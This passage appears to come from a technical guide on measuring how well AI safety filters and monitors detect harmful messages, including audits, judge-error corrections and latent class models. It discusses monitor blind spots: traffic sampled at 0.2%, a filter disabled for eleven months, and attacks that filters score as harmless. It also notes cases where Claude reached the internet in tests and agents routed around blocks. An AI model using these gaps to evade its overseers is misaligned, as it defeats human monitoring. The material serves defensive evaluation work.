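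The weights are hard to find because they are shares of *harmful* messages. An operator can easily count the share of all traffic that comes from tools, but harmful messages may be distributed differently. Confirmed hits give skewed shares because the filter misses more in some roles than in others. With the 20/10/70 mix, tool messages would be 70% of harmful messages but only 63% of B's hits. Dividing each role's hits by its detection rate would correct the shares, but only if the test's rates also hold in live use. If they hold but the mix is unknown, B's overall rate on scanned messages could be anywhere from 72% to 99%.

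If the mix of message roles differs between configurations, Simpson's paradox can produce a larger reversal than the ten-point one described earlier. For example, a team might have tested A when its product was a chatbot and B after the product became an agent.

| | User messages flagged | Tool messages flagged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 873 of 900 (97%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 933 of 1,000 (93.3%) |
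| B | 99 of 100 (99%) | 648 of 900 (72%) | 747 of 1,000 (74.7%) |

B is better in both roles, yet A's overall rate is 18.6 points higher.

Comparing both configurations on the same mix removes the paradox. On A's mix of 90% user messages and 10% tool messages, B would have scored 96.3%, or 3.0 points more than A. B's harder mix lowered its score by 21.6 points, turning that lead into an apparent deficit of 18.6 points. A significance test on the overall rates would still strongly favor A.

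The mix of test items can also change rankings on other kinds of test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 test items under four sampling rules. Changing the rule altered language models' scores and sometimes reversed which of two models scored higher.

### When the gain depends on the role

B's advantage over A is 2 points on user messages, 3 on assistant messages and 12 on tool messages. The effect of switching configurations depends on the role, which statisticians call an interaction between role and configuration. The size of the interaction depends on the scale, and on the odds scale B's larger gain is on user messages.

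To test for an interaction in percentage points, the analyst subtracts B's gain on user messages from its gain on tool messages for each seed. The average difference is 10 points. If the 60 differences have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error is 4.5 points and the p-value is about 0.03. Comparing separate p-values for the two roles would not work, because a gain that is significant on tool messages but not on user messages may be the same size in both.

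Detecting a difference in gain between roles (an interaction) takes a lot of data. With two roles, the same number of trials in each cell and independent trials, the difference between the two gains has twice the standard error of their average. Detecting an interaction as large as the average gain therefore takes four times as many trials as detecting the average gain.

Which filter is better can depend on whether it is judging questions or replies. In the study by She and colleagues, GPT-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, had the second-lowest flip rate of five models on questions and the highest on replies. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions but the lowest of the three Llama Guard models on replies. These differences would be lost in an average over the two tasks, and an operator could reasonably use a different model for each.

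Estimating the gain separately for each role gives noisy results. Assuming the same gain in every role gives 5.7 points, which is impossible for user messages because A already flags 97% of them. Partial pooling, the shrinkage described earlier for harm categories, is a compromise between the two.

Suppose the true gains vary between roles with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measured gain has a standard error of 1 point on user messages and 4 points on tool messages. The estimate for user messages then rises only slightly, from 2 to 2.1 points, while the estimate for tool messages falls from 12 to 9.5 points.

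Three roles are too few to estimate how much gains vary between roles, so the 5 points would be largely an assumption. Analysts should try several values and report whether the conclusion changes. They should also leave the system role out of the calculation, since its gain of zero reflects the filter's settings and would pull the other estimates down. When detection rates are near 100%, pooling works better on the odds scale, which can't produce rates above 100%.

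### Scoring messages or conversations

A low false-alarm rate per message can still disrupt many conversations. Suppose a conversation has 20 harmless messages and counts as flagged if the filter flags any of them. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and false alarms are independent across messages, the chance that the conversation is flagged is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At configuration B's rate of 4%, the chance is about 56%.

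Messages in one conversation are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about drug doses may trigger the filter repeatedly, while most people never do. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of messages, the share of 20-message conversations with at least one false alarm could be as low as 1%, if every message in those conversations is flagged, or as high as 20%, if no conversation has more than one false alarm. Testers should count flagged conversations directly and treat each conversation as a cluster when they calculate margins of error.

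The same rule raises the detection rate. If an attacker sends five harmful tool messages and B has an independent 72% chance of catching each, it catches at least one 99.8% of the time. But in the invented test, B caught at least one of the five rewordings for only 57 of the 60 seeds, or 95%.

Scoring whole conversations can also count false alarms as detections. Suppose a conversation has one harmful tool message and 19 harmless messages. If every message is independent and the false-alarm rates for user messages apply throughout, A flags the conversation 67% of the time but catches the harmful message only 60% of the time. B flags the conversation 87% of the time and catches the harmful message 72% of the time.

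For an agent that can transfer money or delete files, catching one harmful action out of several may not be enough. Ray gives the chance of missing at least one of *H* harmful actions as 1 − (1 − miss rate)^*H*, if the misses are independent. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 harmful actions, this chance is 64%.

This formula doesn't hold once blocking changes what the agent does next. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without one filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. In those five cases, blocking one action had led the agent to take different steps, and another attack worked. Testers can't see this effect in recorded messages, so they need to rerun the agent with the filter on.

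Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *RealHarm* how much the scoring rules matter. They collected 68 conversations from published incidents in which a chatbot misbehaved. They made a safe version of each by rewriting only the chatbot's messages, then tested ten moderation systems and three general language models on both sets.

Many of the moderation systems couldn't process a whole conversation, so Le Jeune and colleagues scored them message by message. An unsafe conversation counted as detected if the system flagged any message from the user or the chatbot. In the safe versions, only flags on the chatbot's messages counted as false alarms. This was sensible because many of the users' messages were problematic, so flagging them was not clearly wrong.

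But the user's messages are the same in both versions. In one incident, a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay denied it. If a filter flagged the question because of the word "Holocaust", the flag would count as a detection in the unsafe version but not as a false alarm in the safe one, even though the filter hadn't recognized anything wrong in Tay's answer. The rules therefore tend to make filters look better at recognizing misbehavior than they are.

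The published false-positive rates also need careful reading because they are false alarms divided by all flags, which is one minus precision. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by the 68 safe conversations.

| System | Unsafe conversations detected | Safe conversations flagged | Published rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 | 35 of 68 | 40.2% | 51.5% |
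| Granite Guardian | 34 of 68 | 17 of 68 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 of 68 | 12 of 68 | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 | 1 of 68 | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma have the same published rate, even though Granite Guardian raised five more false alarms. LLM Guard's published rate also makes it look better than it was, because the filter flagged more than half of the safe conversations.

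GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, had the highest detection count, 61 of 68, with five false alarms. It received whole conversations, and its prompt listed RealHarm's own harm categories, so its lead doesn't show that it would be the better filter under equal conditions.

The paired conversations allow a stricter score for systems that check messages one at a time. A conversation would count as detected only if the system flagged at least one of the chatbot's messages in the unsafe version and none of them in the safe version. Flagging only the user's messages, or flagging everything the chatbot writes, would earn no credit.

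## Auditing live traffic for missed messages

Every test described so far uses labeled messages. To find out how many harmful messages a filter misses in live use, someone has to read messages the filter did not flag.

### Verification bias

Reviewers who read only flagged messages can find only the harmful messages that the filter caught. If they calculated the detection rate from those messages alone, they would get 100% for any filter that caught at least one. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs, for example, when doctors order biopsies only for patients with a positive screening test and so never learn which of the other patients were ill.

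Reading a random sample of unflagged messages still leaves the estimate biased if reviewers count each miss they find only once. In the earlier example, the filter flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 messages, about half of them correctly. Suppose it detects 25% of harmful messages. Reviewers who read every flagged message and 3,000 random unflagged ones would find about 5,000 hits and 45 misses. Dividing 5,000 by 5,045 gives a detection rate of 99%. But they read only one in 330 of the unflagged messages, so each miss they found represents about 330 misses. That makes roughly 15,000 misses and a detection rate of 25%.

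User complaints can't replace this kind of reading. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures harmful content. They found that the measured amount correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, and they note that people don't report content they were looking for. This problem is probably worse for AI models, because the person who receives a harmful answer often asked for it.

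Verification bias distorts comparisons between filters less than it distorts estimates of a single filter's detection rate. If two filters run on the same traffic and reviewers confirm that the first caught 5,000 harmful messages and the second caught 4,000, the second detects 80% as many as the first, regardless of how many both missed.

### A random audit

In the example, the filter leaves 990,000 messages unflagged. If it detects 25% of harmful messages, 15,000 of the unflagged ones are harmful, and a random audit of 3,000 unflagged messages would find about 45. If it detects 99%, only 50 are harmful, and the audit would most likely find none. The audit can therefore distinguish between these two detection rates even though both are consistent with the same number of flags.

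An audit that finds 45 harmful messages gives a 95% interval for the detection rate of about 20% to 32%. If it finds none, the rule of three puts the share of harmful messages among the unflagged ones at no more than 0.1%, or 990 messages. In general, when an audit finds no misses:

lowest plausible detection rate = hits / (hits + 3 × unflagged messages / audited messages)

Here that is 5,000/5,990, or about 83%.

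This limit holds even if test messages don't resemble live ones, because the audit uses live messages. It also holds if one person wrote hundreds of the unflagged messages, because the auditors choose messages at random from a fixed set. Dependence between messages matters only when the operator uses this month's audit to predict next month's detection rate.

Confirming a high detection rate takes a lot of reviewing. To show that detection is above 99%, reviewers would have to read about 59,000 unflagged messages without finding a miss, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at one message a minute. A filter that detects exactly 99% would have about three misses in that sample, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A filter therefore has to be better than 99% to have a good chance of passing.

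Rarer harms require a much larger audit. Suppose reviewers confirm only 50 hits among the flagged messages instead of 5,000. If they then audit 3,000 unflagged messages and find no misses, there could still be as many as 990 in the traffic, so the detection rate could be as low as 5%. To bring that lower limit back to 83%, they would have to read about 300,000 messages.

### Sampling where misses are likely

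Wei and colleagues considered the same problem for platforms reporting recall under the EU's Digital Services Act. They argued that having to label enough random posts to estimate recall could place a disproportionate burden on a company's freedom to conduct business. They proposed stratified sampling, in which a trained classifier groups posts by how likely they are to break the rules, and reviewers label a separate sample from each group. They found in simulations that this reduces the labeling needed to estimate recall, and they also tried it on part of Reddit.

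For a safety filter, auditors could group messages by the filter's own scores. Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages scored fairly high, though below the threshold, and the auditors sample these at a higher rate.

| Unflagged messages | Number | Audited | Each audited message represents | Harmful messages found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 40,000 | 800 | 50 | 240 | 12,000 |
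| Lower scores | 950,000 | 2,200 | 432 | 7 | 3,023 |
| Total | 990,000 | 3,000 | | 247 | 15,023 |

The last column comes from inverse-probability weighting, which counts a message that had a one-in-50 chance of selection as 50 messages. Without the weights, 247 harmful messages in 3,000 would give an estimate of more than 81,000 misses and a detection rate of 6%. The weighted estimate of the detection rate is 25%, and the 95% interval narrows to about 22% to 29%. A simple random audit would need about 8,500 messages to match that precision.

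Pinterest draws a weighted sample like this every day. Its unit is a view, not a message, because the company wants to know how often people see content that breaks its rules. The system gives each item a sampling weight equal to its number of views times the sum of its risk score and a small constant. It then estimates the violating share of views as:

Σ (views × violation / selection probability) / Σ (views / selection probability)

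where "violation" is 1 for items that break the policy and 0 for the rest. The risk score only affects which items reviewers label, never the label itself. If the model behind the score gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. The small constant keeps every item's probability above zero, since no weight can make up for messages that could never have entered the sample.

Dobi and colleagues also monitor the effective sample size, using a formula that gives a lower value when the weights are very unequal. For the audit in the table, it gives about 2,400. This is consistent with the audit's advantage over a larger random sample, because the formula accounts for the precision lost to unequal weights but not the benefit of finding more misses. They therefore also track the number of violations found, which they call the limiting factor for rare harms.

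Another Pinterest system estimates a miss rate directly. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, describe a model that screens images for low quality. People review the items it escalates by default, but they see the items it lets through mainly in audits. The system records each item's probability of being audited, and the miss rate is:

Σ over harmful items found among those let through (1 / audit probability) / Σ over all harmful items found (1 / audit probability)

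Here "harmful" means low-quality, and an item that reviewers were certain to see has a weight of 1. The new model let through 42% of items, up from 20% for its predecessor, and its estimated miss rate was 13.2%, slightly lower than before. That rate covers only the uncertain cases that simpler models passed to the new model, so it excludes any low-quality items they had already cleared.

Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, so that a few rarely sampled items don't dominate the result. The cap can cause misses to be undercounted. If the auditors in the example limited every weight to 200, the seven harmful messages with lower scores would represent 1,400 misses instead of 3,023, and the estimated detection rate would rise from 25% to 27%.

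Those seven messages show the main weakness of sampling by score. They contribute most of the uncertainty, and a filter's worst misses may well be among them, because a filter that doesn't recognize an attack at all gives it a very low score. PromptGuard, for example, rated all 19 attack bundles in the earlier case study as almost certainly harmless. Scores from a different classifier would help find such misses, provided it doesn't miss the same attacks.

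Auditors also have to set sampling rates before they know where the harm is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of AI agents. One monitor covers 25% of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. The cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, an incident involving 50 separate actions has only about a 10% chance of being sampled at all.

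### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. At this scale, an operator would probably use a language model as the judge, and even a very low error rate can ruin the estimate.

Suppose the filter detects 99% of harmful messages, so only 50 of the 990,000 unflagged ones are harmful. Even a judge that most people would call excellent, one that wrongly labels only 0.5% of harmless messages as harmful, would add about 4,950 false misses. The filter would then seem to have caught about 5,000 harmful messages and missed another 5,000, so its detection rate would appear to be 50%.

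Overlooking harmful messages distorts the estimate less, as long as the judge overlooks flagged and unflagged ones equally often. If it overlooks 20% of both, hits and misses shrink by the same proportion and the estimated detection rate stays the same. But messages that the filter misses may also be harder for the judge to recognize. Suppose the filter flagged 5,000 of 20,000 harmful messages, a true detection rate of 25%, and the judge recognizes 95% of the flagged ones but only 40% of the rest. The judge would count 4,750 hits and 6,000 misses, for an estimated detection rate of 44%.

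Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views involve a violation, a judge with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would nearly double the measured rate. They therefore write the judge's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping its detection rate acceptable. They also don't trust a sudden rise in violations until the judge has relabeled the sample and policy experts have checked the items that most affect the result.

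Checking the judge's positives by hand takes little time in a small audit. A judge with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 15 of 3,000 messages, which a person could read in an hour or less. This check removes messages wrongly counted as misses, but it can't recover real misses that the judge overlooked. A second automated stage is riskier. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives, according to thezvi.

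### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, analysts can correct for them. The judge's sensitivity is its detection rate, and its specificity is one minus its false-alarm rate. The share of audited messages that it labels harmful follows the same equation as a filter's flag rate:

labeled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

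true share = (labeled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, and labels 56 of 3,000 unflagged messages harmful, or 1.87%. Without correction, this implies about 18,500 misses and a detection rate of 21%. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the estimated harmful share to 1.53%, which implies about 15,100 misses and a detection rate of 25%.

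Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which first circulated in 2025, apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, meaning examples that both people and the judge have labeled. The error rates are then uncertain too, and the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

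[ *c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *c* is the share of the *n* audited messages that the judge labels harmful, and *θ* is the corrected share. The judge's specificity *q*₀ comes from *m*₀ harmless calibration messages, and its sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ harmful ones.

In an audit of unflagged messages, *θ* is close to zero, so the last term in the brackets almost disappears. Most of the uncertainty about the judge then comes from its specificity, so extra harmless calibration messages help much more than extra harmful ones.

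For the filter that detects 99%, the judge would label about 15 of 3,000 messages harmful, and the correction would reduce the estimated misses to zero. The table shows how low the detection rate could still be, using a 95% margin.

| What the team knows about the judge's specificity | Messages audited | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 3,000 | 64% |
| Estimate from 1,000 harmless messages | 3,000 | 47% |
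| Estimate from 1,000 harmless messages | All 990,000 | 51% |

Running the judge on every unflagged message hardly helps, because the main uncertainty is how often the judge is wrong. If a careful person read 3,000 unflagged messages and found no harm, the lower limit on the detection rate would be 83%, which is higher than the judge could establish by checking every message.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration examples are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is narrow enough to grade a model that answers 30% of questions correctly, but too wide to tell whether 0.005% or 1.5% of unflagged messages are harmful.

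A weak judge widens the margin of error because the variance is divided by *J*², where *J* (Youden's *J*) is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels harmful and harmless messages as harmful equally often. If the judge's sensitivity were 30% instead of 90%, *J* would fall from 0.895 to 0.295 and the margin in this example would triple. When *J* is 0, the judge's labels contain no information about the true share, and the formula divides by zero.

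### Using human labels more directly

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels all the unflagged messages, people label a random sample of them, and the analyst subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall result:

true share = judge's share over all messages − average of (judge's label − human label) in the sample

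Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when samples are large. For the filter that detects 25% of harmful messages, 3,000 human labels combined with the judge would give about as precise an estimate as 7,000 human labels alone.

The judge can also make the estimate worse. For the filter that detects 99%, people would find almost no harmful messages in their sample, and the judge would mainly add noise from its false alarms. The standard error would be about ten times as large as with human labels alone. PPI++, a refined version, avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number chosen to minimize the variance. Here that number would be about 0.01, so the estimate would come almost entirely from the human labels.

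The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the human-labeled sample is drawn at random from the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that if the sample comes from elsewhere, such as an old test set, prediction-powered estimates can be biased, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the sample and the traffic. This is doubtful for a filter audit, because the harmful messages left after filtering are probably harder to recognize than those in an ordinary test set. Pinterest therefore measures its judge's errors on samples drawn the same way as those used for the estimate.

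### One calibration for two filters

Using one calibration set to correct the results of two filters reduces labeling, but it can make the worse filter look better. Suppose filters A and B each leave 990,000 messages unflagged, and A misses 1,000 harmful messages while B misses 2,000. B flags more of the borderline harmless messages that the judge tends to mislabel, so the judge wrongly labels as harmful only 0.2% of the harmless messages B leaves unflagged, compared with 0.5% for A.

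The team measures the judge's error rates on A's unflagged messages and uses those error rates to correct the estimates for both filters. The corrected estimate for A is right, at about 1,000 misses. For B, the judge labels 0.38% of messages harmful, less than the 0.5% the team expects from false alarms alone. The corrected estimate for B is therefore negative, and analysts would normally replace it with zero. This makes B appear perfect, although it misses twice as many harmful messages as A.

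Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this with real data. Two judges graded answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from a public benchmark. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. With a shared calibration, the corrected results ranked the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence. The corrections worked relatively well on mathematics, where the judges' error rates were more similar for the two models.

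In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction could be further from the truth than the judge's raw results. A small *J* makes the error larger, because the correction divides any mismatch by *J*. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the team shouldn't share the calibration. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since the calibration sets may be too small to show the difference.

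For filters, this means that people should label some of the messages that A left unflagged and some that B left unflagged. The team then loses part of the savings that made a shared calibration attractive.

### Eleven months without a filter

Harmful messages can also go unflagged because the filter never receives them. When Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractor platforms, the setting that disabled them also disabled the log of flags. An audit based on the filter's records would have left out all 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Auditors need to sample from the model's records, which include traffic that bypassed the filter.

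Anthropic describes the case in section 4.5.8.2.2 of its August 2026 risk report. The platforms were an obvious place to look for misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admits in the report that many of the outside vendors who vetted the contractors could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker it considers, and that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have gotten a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

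Of the 1,197 transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged in the retrospective review, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and found nothing worse than a handful of possibly dual-use conversations, so unless they made mistakes, none of the 62 was serious.

The result for the red-teaming transcripts is less certain because staff read only a random sample of 30, which also contained nothing clearly concerning. If those 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning at the usual 95% confidence level. A real attacker would also have been hardest to recognize among these transcripts, because red-teamers asked for dangerous information as part of their job.

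For transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag, everything depends on its detection rate. Suppose it flags each concerning transcript independently with the same probability, and staff recognize every one they read. The review found no concerning transcripts outside the internal and red-teaming groups. The largest number that could still exist, at the 95% level, is:

| Sonnet 5's detection rate | Concerning transcripts that could remain |
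|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | about 300 |

The review is strong evidence if Sonnet 5 is good at this task. But if some method of disguising a request fools Sonnet 5 every time, the review gives no upper limit on the number of requests that used that method.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per exchange, Sonnet 5 would have raised about 665,000 flags. It flagged only 1,197 transcripts, so its false-alarm rate must have been far lower. A very strict standard for "high risk" would produce such a low rate, but it would also tend to lower the detection rate.

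If staff had read 3,000 of the 133 million exchanges at random and found nothing harmful, up to 133,000 harmful ones could still remain. To lower that limit to 100, they would have had to read about four million. Measuring Sonnet 5's detection rate would be much more practical. Anthropic could count the red-teaming transcripts in which the red-teamer clearly sought help with biological weapons, then calculate what share Sonnet 5 flagged. That would give a detection rate for the methods the red-teamers used, though not for those of an attacker trying to stay hidden.

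Anthropic also argues from the length of the conversations, which anyone can check without relying on the judge to decide whether they are harmful. Most were short, and the company thinks that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But thezvi objects that a single exchange could be enough for an attacker who is stuck on one step. A person could also spread a project over many short conversations, which a review of one transcript at a time might not connect.

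The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it still raised its assessment of its models' risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". The change is sensible, because a review that finds nothing, with an unknown detection rate, is weaker evidence than a working filter and log.

A review can also miss incidents because it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search used to collect those transcripts had missed another set in which Claude had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group. Correcting for the judge's errors could not have revealed the fourth incident, because the company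 had not scanned the transcripts that contained it.

### Inserting known harmful messages

Operators can detect a missing filter much sooner by regularly sending harmful test messages through their live systems. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check.

Suppose a team sends 20 blatantly harmful messages a day through every live channel and expects the filter to flag nearly all of them. If the filter is off, all 20 go unflagged on the first day. A filter that detects 99% of such messages would essentially never miss all 20 by chance. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, this check could have shortened an eleven-month gap to a day.

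The alarm has to go off when an expected flag is missing. A system that only counts flags would have shown nothing unusual on the contractor platforms, since the log was off too. The monitoring software therefore needs its own list of test messages, so it can check whether a flag arrived for each one.

The test messages also have to take the same route as real traffic. Tests through the public service would have passed every day while the contractor platforms had no filter. Test accounts can also cause problems if the system treats them as internal, because a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's filters. A team needs test accounts with the same settings as ordinary users on each platform, including platforms that nobody thinks of as part of the product.

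Smaller failures take longer to find. If detection of the inserted messages falls from 99% to 90%, expected misses rise from 0.2 to 2 a day. One bad day is weak evidence of a drop, but over a week the team would expect about 14 misses instead of one or two. As in any test, the inserted messages should come from many different seed requests.

Inserted messages test the deployed configuration, which a laboratory test can't guarantee. But they measure detection only for the kinds of messages the team inserts. The filter in the example could flag 99% of the inserted messages and still detect only 25% of the harmful messages that users send. Inserting more messages of the same kinds would make the 99% estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

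Harmful requests don't always test the output filter, because if the model refuses one, there is no harmful reply to flag. To test that filter, the team has to supply harmful replies itself, and it should make sure that real users never receive them.

Operators can also insert messages they already know to be harmful or harmless into the audit. If they mix 200 harmful messages into the ones a judge reviews, and the judge recognizes 150, the judge's sensitivity on those kinds of messages is about 75%. They can measure its specificity the same way with harmless messages. They have to remove all the inserted messages before estimating the filter's detection rate, or they will count their own test messages as live misses.

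## Estimating detection from several imperfect filters

An audit needs a judge whose labels are correct or whose error rates have been measured on labeled messages. An operator may have neither, for example because privacy rules stop anyone from reading the traffic. An operator that runs two or more filters on the same messages can still count how often they agree and disagree. With enough assumptions, it can use those counts to estimate how much the filters miss.

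### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. If 80% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 80% of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for two filters, C and D, that scan the same 10,000 messages. C catches 400 harmful messages, D catches 300, and 240 of these are the same messages. C therefore caught 240 of D's 300, or 80%. If C is just as good at catching the messages that D missed, its overall detection rate is also 80%, and the total number of harmful messages is:

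C's catches × D's catches / catches in common = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

D's detection rate is then 60%. Together the filters caught 460 messages, so 40 got past both.

Someone still has to check which flagged messages are harmful. Suppose C also flags 190 harmless messages and D flags 950, with 19 in common. An operator who can't distinguish these false alarms from correct flags has 590 flags from C, 1,250 from D and 259 from both. The formula then gives 2,847 harmful messages and a detection rate of 21% for C. The two filters' false alarms rarely coincide, so the formula counts most of them as harmful messages that the other filter missed.

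Reviewers only have to read flagged messages to confirm catches, which is much less work than searching the unflagged ones. But the method can't count harmful messages that neither filter can recognize. If the traffic contained another 500 harmful messages disguised so that neither filter could detect them, all three counts would stay the same, but C's true detection rate would be 40%.

### The Hui–Walter model

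In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter published a method for medical tests that doesn't require anyone to confirm the positives. It is a latent class model, which treats the truth about each case as a hidden category and looks for the error rates that best explain the observed results. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, set out its equations for tests of tuberculosis in cattle. For two filters, let π be the prevalence, *s* a filter's detection rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The four possible outcomes for a message have these probabilities:

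- Both flag: π*s*_C*s*_D + (1 − π)*f*_C*f*_D
- Only C flags: π*s*_C(1 − *s*_D) + (1 − π)*f*_C(1 − *f*_D)
- Only D flags: π(1 − *s*_C)*s*_D + (1 − π)(1 − *f*_C)*f*_D
- Neither flags: π(1 − *s*_C)(1 − *s*_D) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*_C)(1 − *f*_D)

The four proportions must add up to 1, so one population of messages gives only three independent observations for five unknowns. A second population adds three observations but only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six observations and six unknowns.

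Using more filters reduces the number of populations needed. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* (Otero-Abad, Armua-Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) gives Hui and Walter's rule that *R* tests need at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1) populations. Two filters therefore need two populations, while three need only one, because their eight possible combinations of results provide seven independent proportions for estimating seven unknowns.

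The model makes three assumptions:

1. The populations differ in prevalence.
2. Each filter has the same detection rate and the same false-alarm rate in both populations.
3. The filters are conditionally independent. Once it is known whether a message is harmful, one filter's result doesn't help to predict the other's.

Conditional independence concerns two filters' results on one message, not the dependence between trials from one seed request.

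### Solving a small example

Suppose C and D also scan 10,000 messages from a second product, where harmful requests are more common. Nobody reads any of the messages.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 259 | 976 |
| Only C flags | 331 | 784 |
| Only D flags | 991 | 1,024 |
| Neither flags | 8,419 | 7,216 |

Let *J* be a filter's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, and let Δ be the second population's prevalence minus the first's.

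1. C's flag rate rises from 5.9% to 17.6% between the populations, and D's rises from 12.5% to 20.0%. Since the error rates stay the same, these rises must equal *J*_C × Δ = 0.117 and *J*_D × Δ = 0.075.
2. In the first population, both filters flag a message 0.0259 − 0.059 × 0.125 = 0.0185 more often than they would if their flags were unrelated. In the second, the excess is 0.0624. The model says that each excess equals π(1 − π)*J*_C*J*_D.
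3. Dividing each excess by 0.117 × 0.075 removes *J*_C and *J*_D. This gives π₁(1 − π₁) = 2.11Δ² and π₂(1 − π₂) = 7.11Δ².
4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 1 − π₁ − π₂ = 5Δ. Because π₂ − π₁ = Δ, substitution gives Δ² = 0.0225, so Δ is either 0.15 or −0.15.

Both values of Δ reproduce the table exactly.

| | Δ = 0.15 | Δ = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the two populations | 5% and 20% | 95% and 80% |
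| C's detection and false-alarm rates | 80% and 2% | 2% and 80% |
| D's detection and false-alarm rates | 60% and 10% | 10% and 60% |

The right-hand column is the mirror solution, which swaps the labels "harmful" and "harmless". The analyst can't rule it out from the counts, so has to assume that the filters flag harmful messages more often than harmless ones. This assumption is usually safe, as *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* points out, because one solution is far more plausible than the other. Nobody would believe that 95% of ordinary traffic is harmful. The assumption is risky only when a filter might be worse than chance.

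### Finding two suitable populations

The populations must differ clearly in prevalence. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasite test in African livestock, the researchers planned to use live animals and animals at slaughterhouses as the two populations. But the infection was about equally common in both, so they merged the two groups and relied on prior assumptions about one of the tests.

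Live traffic makes this problem worse because harmful messages are rare in every population. If prevalence were 0.1% in one population and 0.2% in the other, D's flag rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points. Even with a million messages from each population, the standard error of that rise would be about 0.04 points. Rydevik and colleagues simulated trials with 10,000 to 100,000 cattle and found that confirming near-perfect specificity requires very large samples. They recommend first running a small pilot study with known answers, then adding its results to those of the larger study, where the answers are unknown.

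The second assumption, that a filter's error rates are equal across populations, is harder to satisfy. Populations are easiest to separate by message role or kind of harm, but a filter's error rates differ across these groups. In the invented test, Configuration B flagged 99% of harmful texts sent as user messages but only 72% of the same texts sent as tool messages.

Suppose the first population consists of tool messages, where C detects 80% and D detects 60%, and the second consists of user messages, where they detect 90% and 70%. With the same prevalences and false-alarm rates as before, the model's estimates would be 92% for C and 72% for D. Each estimate is higher than that filter's true rate in either population. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* mentions limited simulation work in which the estimates were likewise biased toward a test's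 sensitivity in the high-prevalence population.

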